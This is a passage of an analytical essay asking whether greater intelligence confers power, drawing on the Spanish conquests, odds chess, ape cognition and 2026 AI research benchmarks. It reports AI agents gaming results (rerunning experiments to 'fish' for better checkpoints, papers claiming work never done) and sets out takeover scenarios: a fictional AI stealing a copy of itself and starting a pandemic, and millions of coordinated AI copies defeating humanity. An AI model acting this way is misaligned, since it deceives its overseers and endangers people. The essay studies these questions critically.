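| March 2026 | A queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Masters and grandmasters, over 400 games | Only Jeffery Xiong beat it overall, 20–14 |

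Xiong has a blitz rating above 2700 and still had a losing record on the first day. Kaufman calls the contest's starting position resignable, meaning that a serious player would normally give up at once.

The engine wins these games by keeping the position complicated and waiting. It avoids even exchanges, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, and it often aims for blocked positions where the human sees no safe way to use the extra material. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as scored by a second engine, Stockfish, and some players lost with an accuracy over 90%.

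Time matters nearly as much as material, because a weaker mind with time to think can keep much of its material advantage. Leela performed at 2909 in blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50. It performed at 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, about 600 points lower, although the opponents were different. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, suggested that Nakamura would be about level with Leela at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. In slow games, Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds.

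Intelligence also needs a minimum of resources to win. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, from The Intrinsic Perspective, proposes a chess game in which the superintelligence has only its king and pawns. An ordinary player beats it by trading pieces until nothing is left.

So a lead in ability can make up for a surprising amount of material. It is harder to say that the lead is in raw intelligence, because much of what looks like cleverness is stored experience. Leela's network learned from an enormous number of games, and the odds bots have played over a million more against people online. Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that most of AI's famous successes in games came from systems finely tuned to a single game, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*. A strict test of raw intelligence would match a clever beginner against an experienced but less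 clever player. Odds chess is closer to a match between two experienced players, one a genius and the other a human who starts with more pieces.

### What a closed game leaves out

Both players in a chess game know all the rules and can see the whole board, whereas Moctezuma's opponents arrived with animals he had never seen, from a place he had never heard of. A chess engine can also calculate exactly where each piece will be after a sequence of moves, but most things in the world can't be predicted that precisely. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* shows how quickly prediction fails even in a simple machine. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times (5¹²), to the size of the bumper. No amount of intelligence can overcome this without a way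 to measure or steer the ball as it moves.

Chess also restricts what the weaker side can use. In Kaufman's contest, anyone he suspected of getting help from an engine would have lost the prize. People in a real conflict would have no reason to accept such a rule. Windows on Theory, a blog on theoretical computer science, objects to comparing loss of control with chess because humans can and will use every tool they have against an AI, including other AI.

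Chess also leaves out some ways an abler side could gain an advantage. An engine can't make new pieces, and it can't persuade its opponent's pieces to change sides, which is roughly what Cortés did in Tlaxcala. The extent to which skill makes up for material in chess could therefore understate the value of ability elsewhere as easily as overstate it. Kaufman's results are good evidence that a large material lead doesn't guarantee safety from a much abler opponent, but they are little help in estimating how large a lead would.

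### Humans and other apes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) set much of the agenda for this debate, pointed out that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans aren't stronger than gorillas, and their advantage seems to come from their brains. The argument is that if a moderate difference in brains let humans dominate gorillas so completely, something that exceeded human intelligence by a similar margin would dominate humans.

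Human dominance over other apes is much better evidence than the conquest that greater intelligence brings power, because humans and other apes differ in intelligence. But they also differ in culture. Humans inherit tools, languages and techniques that no individual could have invented, while other apes inherit very little of the kind. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans dominate mainly because they accumulate culture and only secondarily because each of them is clever. His evidence includes cases of European explorers who starved where local people lived well.

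Two pieces of evidence favour Henrich's side. First, human brains have been about their present size for well over a hundred thousand years, and for most of that time people were scarce and lived by hunting and gathering. They began to farm, build cities and crowd out other species on a large scale without any comparable growth in their brains. Second, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, and much better on the social tasks, which included learning a solution by watching someone else. Toddlers are a limited guide to adults, who are far better than any chimpanzee at abstract reasoning, although adults have also had years of teaching.

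The weak point in the reply is that chimpanzees don't accumulate culture on the human scale, presumably because of something about their minds. If so, a difference in individual ability did cause human dominance, through culture and over a very long time. The comparison therefore keeps some force, because a new ability can matter a great deal if it lets knowledge accumulate in a way that was impossible before. But the ape case gives no reason to think that one brilliant human, placed among gorillas without tools or companions, would rule them within a year.

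Applying the comparison to AI also requires some idea of what a similar margin would be. Kevin Kelly writes on his blog, The Technium, that scientists have no single scale for ranking a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, so there may be no measurable distance between apes and humans by which an AI could exceed humans in turn. There might still be a threshold past which machine intelligence would shoot ahead, as human intelligence did past the chimpanzee's. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are assuming one, but considers such a jump far from certain.

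### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Reasoning alone can go a long way in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory and the definitions and earlier theorems it depends on are already in print. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of these open problems.

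On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely any efficient method can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A new construction can't be taken from an earlier case, so finding one comes close to raw intelligence.

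This is a cleaner test of intelligence than chess in one respect, because human mathematicians had access to the same published papers and hadn't solved these problems. It is also a better test than the conquest because we know the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. But the comparison doesn't hold resources fixed, since OpenAI had a great deal of computing power. The model had also learned from the mathematics people had already written, so it started with a lot of accumulated experience.

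How much greater intelligence helps with a problem depends on whether the people working on it lack reasoning or facts. Moctezuma's sages, who searched their books for some mention of the strangers, lacked facts. A better reasoner might have inferred more from the reports of ships and horses, but couldn't have deduced the size of Spain. Mathematics is probably among the fields where better reasoning helps most, because little is missing except the argument.

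### Capability and power

In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the time its training ends. It then steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. The story doesn't separate the ability to solve hard problems from the ability to get one's way in the world. Kraus objects that the first doesn't guarantee the second.

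Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Capability is what a system can do, and power is the ability to change one's surroundings. They think power is what matters about AI, and that capability turns into power only under conditions that people can influence. In his summary of the essay, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts that have clouded thinking about advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and more and more human work to consist of exercising that control.

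The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* argues that many of the limits on an AI's power are outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan's slides of the same name compare chess with writing and medical research, and argue that most tasks aren't like chess. A faster calculator can go far beyond people at chess because human brains are the bottleneck, but medical researchers also lack the results of trials that nobody has run yet.

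The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, until someone pointed out that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means handling abstract concepts, the most powerful people plainly aren't the most intelligent. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you, and that games such as Go and Diplomacy give a false impression because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. His account of power fits Cajamarca well, where Pizarro gained so much by seizing Atahualpa because millions of people obeyed Atahualpa.

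Patel thinks intelligence brings power to groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones for the finding that IQ is only modestly related to income among individuals but strongly related to success among nations. The national correlation is hard to interpret because rich countries also have the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Patel makes the point better with the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the usual commercial ways and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

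The normal-technology view, which once excluded scenarios of very rapid takeoff, has changed since 2025. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defends the framework unless and until some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously enough to start measuring progress towards it. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as the October proofs, and open-ended tasks such as AI research, where reviewers have so far rejected the agents' papers.

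Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They start from this delay and ask whether regulators could make testing faster, which would narrow the gap between capability and power by human choice. The example applies less well to takeover. A drug company waits for trials because the law and its patients' safety require it to, but an AI trying to seize control wouldn't apply for approval. Bottlenecks that depend on obedience might not slow it down, though physical experiments, factories and rivals still would.

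People who expect superhuman ability to become power usually describe how this would happen, for example through persuasion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, collects statements that a superintelligence would know exactly which words would make people do what it wants, and that it could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. These forecasts don't address Patel's point that people are more likely to follow those they trust than those who argue best. A reader of Patel's essay had a stronger reply. Few people have both a physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, but developers could train both into one AI and run thousands of copies that work together.

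The other main route is technology. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. As in the conquest, the losing side would be no less intelligent than the winners. The cavalrymen would lose because the modern army has two more centuries of engineering behind it. The comparison therefore supports a victory for intelligence only if a superintelligence could do something like two centuries of engineering in a short time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could, because it would think thousands of times faster than people, use simulations, learn everything it could from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that such techniques could speed research up a great deal, but he doubts that they would make it easy to invent microscopic self-replicating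 factories, especially for a system only moderately better than humans.

Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI could take over doesn't require superior intelligence. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that a company has built an AI only about as capable as a person working remotely. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the company could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky thinks that a population this large, with human skills, could defeat humanity if it coordinated to do so. This may be a better argument for worrying about takeover than the one from superior intelligence, but it relies on numbers and resources, which the Spaniards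 lacked when they landed. It also relies on the copies acting together, and Kraus points out that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then, and that people might not need to align them perfectly to stop most of them from joining in.

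## Accumulated experience

Cortés had lived in the Caribbean for well over a decade before he sailed for Mexico, and had taken part in the conquest of Cuba. The men he learned from had earlier conquests to learn from too. Castile finished conquering the Canary Islands in 1496, after almost a century of attempts. On Tenerife, the last island to fall, the islanders routed Alonso Fernández de Lugo's army in 1494. He came back the next year and won, with several of the island's kingdoms on his side. On Hispaniola in 1503, the governor Nicolás de Ovando invited dozens of chiefs to a friendly gathering and had his men kill them.

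By 1519 Spaniards had already set one local power against another and used a meeting as a trap. Restall argues that seizing a local ruler was routine by then, which makes it easier to explain Cortés's methods without supposing he was unusually clever.

### How word of Mexico and Peru spread

Most of what Cortés knew about Mexico itself came from two earlier voyages. In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba sailed from Cuba to Yucatán, where Maya warriors killed about half his men and wounded him so badly that he died soon after getting home. His crew saw stone towns and a little gold and brought back two Maya captives to train as interpreters. In 1518 Juan de Grijalva followed the coast as far as Mexica territory, traded for gold and heard of a great power inland. Cortés then hired Antón de Alaminos, the pilot on both voyages, and several of Grijalva's men.

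Cortés also found better interpreters on the way. Off Yucatán he picked up Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had survived a shipwreck in 1511 and learned Maya. Soon afterwards a defeated Maya town gave him a group of enslaved women, including Malintzin, who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl. Todorov admired how Cortés found out which local groups were enemies, but Cortés could do this only because Aguilar and Malintzin had spent years learning the languages.

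Indigenous people could learn about the Spaniards in the same way. One of the captive interpreters ran off in Tabasco and, according to Bernal Díaz, urged the people there to attack. Gonzalo Guerrero, who survived the same shipwreck as Aguilar, stayed with his Maya family, and Spaniards later blamed him for how well the Maya fought.

Pizarro had been in the Americas for more than twenty years when he met Atahualpa. He was with Vasco Núñez de Balboa when Balboa reached the Pacific in 1513, and he had made two voyages down the coast towards Peru, on which he too took local boys to train as interpreters. Kokotajlo, relying on Prescott, says Pizarro even questioned Cortés in person. Both men were in Spain in the late 1520s, so they could have met, but Pizarro could have learned the outline of Cortés's conquest of Mexico from almost anyone.

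Part of that story may have been false. Cortés's letter about the early arrest of Moctezuma was in print by 1522. If Townsend is right to doubt that account in *Burying the White Gods*, Pizarro copied a plan that had never worked as Cortés described. The plan still worked at Cajamarca, so the idea Pizarro took from Mexico was useful even if the report behind it was wrong.

### What the Mexica and the Incas could have known

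The Spaniards had been learning about American peoples since 1492, while the Mexica had about two years to learn about the Spaniards after sighting their first ship in 1517. Moctezuma's watchers and painters used those two years well, but they could report only what the Spaniards were doing at the time. News of Hispaniola, where most of the people had died within a generation of Columbus's arrival, would have been more useful.

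Some news of Hispaniola may have reached Mexico. Kokotajlo gathered from Prescott that the Maya had heard a little about the island, and Mexica merchants traded on the edge of Maya country. It is hard to check what people in Tenochtitlan knew, because Townsend counts only sixteen surviving books from before the conquest, none of them from the capital, where the Spaniards burned the most. No indigenous account survives from the 1520s or 1530s either.

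Inca relay runners carried messages hundreds of miles in a few days, and officials kept records on knotted cords. But the runners stopped at the frontier, and the Incas had no regular contact with Mexico.

Kokotajlo thinks that if the Mexica had somehow watched Spain and Hispaniola unseen for twenty years, they would probably have crushed Cortés and much larger forces after him. This is a guess, but the scenario changes only what the Mexica knew, so it illustrates what knowledge of earlier conquests would have been worth.

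Japan is a rough real-life example of people learning from somebody else's defeat. Its rulers followed China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War of 1839–42 through Dutch and Chinese reports, and the Dutch warned them that American warships were coming before Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. Japan gave way on trade at first, then rearmed and stayed independent. We can't conclude from this that knowledge saved Japan, because Perry wanted ports and treaties, which are much easier to survive than an invasion.

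### Five hundred local warriors

To argue that equipment wasn't enough, Kokotajlo imagines that Cortés finds 500 local warriors, gives them all of his equipment, trains them to use it expertly and leaves. He doubts they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did, and he attributes the difference in outcome to experience. He adds that they perhaps could have succeeded under an exceptional commander.

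The thought experiment keeps the equipment and the skill in using it but replaces the people, which changes much more than their experience of conquest. The 500 warriors would not have represented a distant king or had ships bringing more men. They would have come from a local town whose neighbours might have had old reasons to distrust it. Smallpox would have killed them as readily as it killed other people in Mexico. Even if Kokotajlo is right that they would have failed, any of these differences could be the reason.

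It's also unclear how much we can learn from the doubt. Anyone who imagines the 500 warriors compares them with Cortés already knowing that he won. In early 1519 a sensible observer would have doubted that Cortés could take over Mexico, too. If he and the warriors each had a 10% chance, "I doubt it" would be the right answer for both, and we couldn't infer from it what experience added.

Something like the experiment later happened in the Pacific. In 1790 Kamehameha, a chief on the island of Hawaii, acquired cannon and a small ship, along with two British sailors who helped him use them. By 1810 he ruled the whole archipelago. In New Zealand, the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika came home in 1821 with several hundred muskets and raided much of the North Island, but he never ruled it, and his enemies soon had muskets too. Neither leader had the Spaniards' experience of overseas conquest. Kamehameha's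 success is only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's intuition, because he was also an exceptional commander who had fought in the islands' wars all his life.

### Explorers who starved

The starving explorers in Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) are better evidence that able people can fail because they lack inherited knowledge.

In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they ground and made into cakes. The explorers learned to gather it and make flour, but they seem to have missed part of the preparation. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha method made it much safer. The men ate large amounts and kept getting weaker. Wills, a trained scientific observer, wrote in his journal that he couldn't understand what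 was wrong with the nardoo. He and Burke died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Sir John Franklin's expedition met a similar end in the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island in 1846, and all 129 men died in a region where Netsilik Inuit hunted seals. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel, and did well.

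Henrich's examples also include a conquistador, Pánfilo de Narváez, who took about 300 men into Florida in 1528. Narváez had fought in Jamaica, Cuba and Mexico, and had led the force that landed in 1520 to arrest Cortés, but he didn't know how to live off the land in Florida. Only four of the men who went inland with him are known to have survived, after years among local peoples. In Mexico and Peru, by contrast, farmers had already grown the food, and the Spaniards could eat what they were given or took. Their experience was valuable in places that worked like the ones where they had gained it.

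These stories can be read in other ways. Burke drove the Yandruwandha away by firing his pistol while they were still bringing him fish, so pride was partly to blame. Franklin's crews were sick, and the hundred or so men who left the ships may have been more than that coast could feed. The Netsilik lived there in small groups and sometimes starved too. Henrich also chose expeditions that had failed. And the first people to reach the Arctic and the Australian desert had nobody to teach them, so somebody must have worked out how to survive there. The psychologist Steven Pinker puts more weight on this ability to work things out, arguing that people live by reasoning about how plants, animals and tools behave.

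Henrich answers that people worked out such methods over many generations, often without understanding why they worked. The nardoo case supports him, since nobody knew about vitamin B1 in 1861. But a much abler mind with a laboratory might have found the problem in a week. The explorers show that normal human intelligence can't replace local knowledge in a few months, which leaves open what a greater intelligence could do.

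### What a better mind still has to find out

A little information theory gives one limit. Suppose a newcomer has to find out which of N equally likely possibilities is true, and each observation gives only a yes or a no. However clever the newcomer is, the average number of observations needed, n, satisfies:

$$n \ge \log_2 N$$

Checking 1,000 possibilities one at a time takes about 500 observations on average, and the minimum is about ten. Intelligence can therefore cut the number from about 500 to about ten, but no further. Experience helps in a different way, by ruling out possibilities before the first observation. Pizarro didn't need to test every possible way of controlling an empire, because he had heard of one that was supposed to have worked.

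Real observations usually provide more information than a yes or no, and a better theory can also rule out possibilities, so an intelligent newcomer might learn a great deal from very few observations. How much the limit matters depends on how hard the observations are to make. Ten chemical tests are far easier to carry out than ten attempted conquests.

AI researchers can give the same model more or less experience and compare the results, which historians can't do with people of the past. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at a set of unfamiliar puzzle games until it was allowed to keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. It then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The changes let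 the model remember more of what it had tried, but didn't alter its underlying ability.

ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks, from software engineering to games. Averaged over the tasks, a model's best score so far, S, rose with time t along this curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here S_max is the score the model approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. A faster learner has a smaller t_mid. The speed of learning has doubled about every three months among leading models released since September 2025. The models were making some use of what they had learned, since one long run beat a series of fresh starts. This comparison matters because a best-so-far score would also rise if a model just kept guessing.

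AI models don't always improve with experience. In a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, several leading models didn't improve over 30 games of a complex board game, even though they could take notes.

### Where an AI could get its experience

An AI's most obvious source of experience is the written human record. Pizarro couldn't read, whereas a language model has learned from accounts of far more wars, coups and negotiations than any conquistador could have heard about. But those accounts often leave out how people got their results. *EdgeBench* notes that even good data tends to omit trial and error, the weighing of evidence and changes of plan. Accounts of conquest are also unreliable, because most come from the winners. And people can read the same books, so a history of coups also helps those guarding against one.

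Simulation can supply experience that nobody has written down. A chess engine can play millions of games against itself because its programmers know the rules exactly. Nobody knows the rules of politics that well. If an AI simulates a country's response to a coup, the simulated generals will do what the AI already believes generals do, so it can work out what its beliefs imply but can't find out that they are wrong.

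Pooling is the source of experience with no close human equivalent. News of Mexico took a few years to become useful in Peru, while a thousand copies of an AI could share everything they learned within minutes. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared studies, reviews and chat rooms for twelve weeks. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents reliably checked work when they could run the code, but produced few new ideas. About two-thirds of them ran on Claude models. Sharing helps most when the members know different things, but copies of one model start with the same beliefs and probably the same blind spots, so they would first have to gain experience in different parts of the world.

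### Research as a test

AI research can show how well models do when nothing they have read contains the answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper. Neither had seen the paper, whose method has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

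GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous measure, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for how much the model's method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods the model already knew. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better results by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained).

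Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, but still fell short of its result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad experiments. Having read about the method was not enough to make it work, as one would expect if papers leave out much of the know-how. Still, the comparison is with a single human success that Epoch AI picked after the fact, and Owen and Bye don't report how a second human team would have done with the same computing time.

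Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less well-defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results on a six-point scale. One got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

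The agents did all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the experts', but they dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. When AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts, the agents added caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, except that the agent spent all its money in just over two days.

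Knowing when an experiment is too small, or when to abandon a project, seems like something researchers learn by finishing a few projects. Kirgis and colleagues similarly suggest that the models misjudge time because they learned from people, for whom a few hours is not long. The models don't seem to take into account that they could revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. But the team disagreed about whether the main problem was creativity, judgement or getting stuck on an early idea. There were also only two papers, the graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and the core team says it was already sceptical about runaway self-improvement.

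### Newer results

In later tests, newer models did much better on some kinds of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code, and compared them with the best of at least two human experts on each problem. The expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *REE* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 scientific problems. Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%, mostly by adapting or combining known methods.

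In both tests the agents got a score soon after each attempt, so they could build up experience as they went. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a good one would have to establish. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. The checks found that 114 had integrity problems, such as claims of work the agents had never done. The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also a contestant and had the best record on integrity.

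AI models also still have difficulty choosing what to work on. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields later wrote. The models often found the right general direction but had more trouble turning it into a concrete approach. This comparison measures agreement with other researchers, not whether a proposal is right, so a brilliant proposal could score badly.

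Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence could stand in for experience, and these results make that more plausible for some parts of a takeover than for others. An AI can practise breaking into computers thousands of times on copies of real systems and find out at once whether it succeeded. It could also practise persuasion on people, but the feedback would be slower and less certain. It can't rehearse holding on to power over a country whose people are trying to take that power back. The Spaniards had to learn that from real attempts, and other Spaniards could try again after Hernández de Córdoba lost half his men. An AI whose first attempt failed might not get a second, and the people who stopped it would have gained experience too.

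## Weapons, horses and ships

Cortés brought little equipment to Mexico. By Bernal Díaz's count, he sailed with 16 horses, 32 crossbowmen, 13 men with handguns and 14 pieces of artillery. He took 15 horses on the first march inland, according to Townsend in *Burying the White Gods*. He had much more equipment by the start of the siege, and nearly all of the additions had come by sea.

| | On landing, 1519 | Before the siege, 28 April 1521 |
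|---|---|---|
| Horses | 16 | 86 |
| Crossbowmen and handgunners | 45 | 118 |
| Foot soldiers with swords | about 450 | about 700 |
| Cannon | 14 | 18 |

### Swords and armour

Most of the Spaniards fought on foot with a sword. In the passage that Far Outliers reprints, Restall rates the sword as their best weapon, worth more than a horse, a gun and a war dog put together. It was longer and less brittle than the obsidian-edged weapons of Mexico, and longer and sharper than the clubs and copper-tipped axes of the Andes. A Spaniard could fight for hours, kill many people and come away with bruises and light cuts.

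The sword worked best in a formation. Douglas Daniel, in *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs*, argues that historians have paid too much attention to hardware and too little to drill. Spanish infantry had learned in the Italian wars to stand shoulder to shoulder and move together. Mexica warriors needed about six feet between them to swing their obsidian-edged clubs, so a warrior at the front probably faced more than one Spaniard, unless spearmen filled the gaps. Díaz recalled that any soldier who left the ranks was wounded at once. On the causeways in 1520 the Spaniards had no room to form ranks, which helps explain their heavy losses there. On at least two other occasions, enemies trapped and killed more than forty Spaniards in a gorge.

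Townsend says metal armour made the Spaniards nearly impervious to arrows. Kokotajlo objects that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for the local quilted cotton, which was more comfortable and "almost as good". This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the two sides were evenly equipped. Cotton could stop much of what the Mexica threw and shot at the Spaniards, but Spanish crossbow bolts and lead shot went straight through it when Mexica warriors wore it.

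### Crossbows and guns

The harquebus, an early handgun, was slow and unreliable. Its barrel needed a support, and Kokotajlo puts the reloading time at two minutes. Damp powder wouldn't fire, and European soldiers hadn't yet learned to fire in alternating ranks. Restall thinks a gunner was lucky to get off one shot before using the gun as a club.

Townsend rates guns and crossbows more highly because they killed from a distance. Indigenous accounts support her. In the Annals of Tlatelolco, a Nahuatl history probably from the mid-1540s, guns and iron bolts kill the war leaders. The Florentine Codex describes how a crossbow bolt hissed as it flew and went right through people. The writers had no reason to flatter the Spaniards, though they may have found it easier to admit defeat by strange machines than by swordsmen. Restall was also generalising about the whole of the Americas, much of which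 is more humid than the Valley of Mexico.

Cannon were hard to move in a country without draught animals or suitable roads. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo concluded from Prescott that cannon were useful mainly for knocking down fortifications.

### Horses

Townsend thinks three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Armed riders also got food for the army by surprising villages and markets. At Cintla, on the Gulf coast, 13 horsemen broke a large Maya force that was fighting the Spanish infantry. At Otumba, days after the Spanish fled Tenochtitlan, riders in groups of five repeatedly charged through the Mexica ranks, aiming for the commanders whose standards their soldiers followed.

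In Europe this kind of charge was becoming outdated because infantry with long pikes could stop it. Machiavelli's *Art of War*, published in 1521, allows only 300 horsemen to 6,000 foot soldiers. Daniel calls cavalry the "arm of decision" in Mexico because nobody there had infantry trained to withstand it. Still, the Mexica sometimes stopped cavalry without such training. At Xochimilco, a crowd of warriors with improvised pikes stopped a charge at a bridge and pulled Cortés from his horse.

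Horses were also much less useful in streets and on causeways, so during the siege the attackers spent weeks levelling houses and filling causeway gaps so that horses could get through. The war in Peru shows the effect of terrain even more clearly. In 1536 the Inca general Quizo Yupanqui trapped several Spanish columns in mountain gorges and destroyed them. He then attacked Lima, on the flat coastal plain, where Spanish cavalry killed him.

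Restall's critic in Times Higher Education compares the mounted lancer to the T34, a Soviet tank from the Second World War. Kokotajlo also ranked horses first on his list. For Mexico, he added ships at the bottom, then wondered whether they belonged higher.

### The brigantines

Tenochtitlan stood in a lake, and its defenders could shoot from canoes at anyone on the causeways. Montero García (2023) argues that the causeways were too narrow and well defended for a land attack to succeed, so Cortés had to control the water. His shipbuilder, Martín López, built 13 brigantines, small sailing vessels with oars, most of them a little over 40 feet long. Mira Caballos, a Spanish historian, finds that the fleet took a third of the Spaniards and most of the artillery, along with about 2,000 canoes from the city of Texcoco.

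The brigantines ran down canoes by the dozen, and Cortés wrote that they were the key to the war. But canoe crews learned to zigzag so that the gunners couldn't aim, and they once lured two brigantines into shallow water and captured them.

The design of the brigantines was Spanish, and their sails, rigging and ironwork came from the ships that Cortés had scuttled on the coast. Indigenous people supplied much of the rest. Tlaxcalans felled and shaped the timber, and about 8,000 porters carried the parts more than 60 miles over the mountains. At Texcoco, some 40,000 people working in relays for 50 days dug a canal to the lake, 12 feet wide, 12 feet deep and 1.7 miles long. People in the region had been building canals and dikes for centuries, so the Spaniards were using local technology as well as their own.

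### Ocean shipping

In Townsend's view, the ships that crossed the ocean mattered more than any weapon or horse already in Mexico. After fleeing Tenochtitlan, Cortés sent two expeditions with treasure to buy horses and arms. Before they returned, seven ships carrying men and supplies had appeared off the coast, because word of Mexico had spread. Three more came in early 1521. Cortés built forts along the road to the sea before he began the siege. During the siege, when the Mexica had captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards and many allies had left, another ship brought powder and crossbows.

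Ships could also bring enemies, such as the force that came to arrest Cortés in 1520. But the Spaniards could replace a lost army from overseas, while the Mexica had no way to threaten Cuba or Spain.

### How big was the gap?

Townsend calls the technological gap huge and thinks it settled the outcome, partly because it let the Spaniards keep their allies. Kokotajlo agrees that the conquistadors won through technology but says their advantage was far from godlike. He says their armour was "similar but better" and that they were nearly wiped out several times.

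Both sides can point to good evidence. In 1521 Cortés fought for weeks in open country before the first Spaniard of that campaign died of wounds, but the year before he had lost hundreds of men on the causeways in one night. The same equipment gave an enormous advantage on a plain and a small one in a confined space, so no single estimate of the advantage applies to both.

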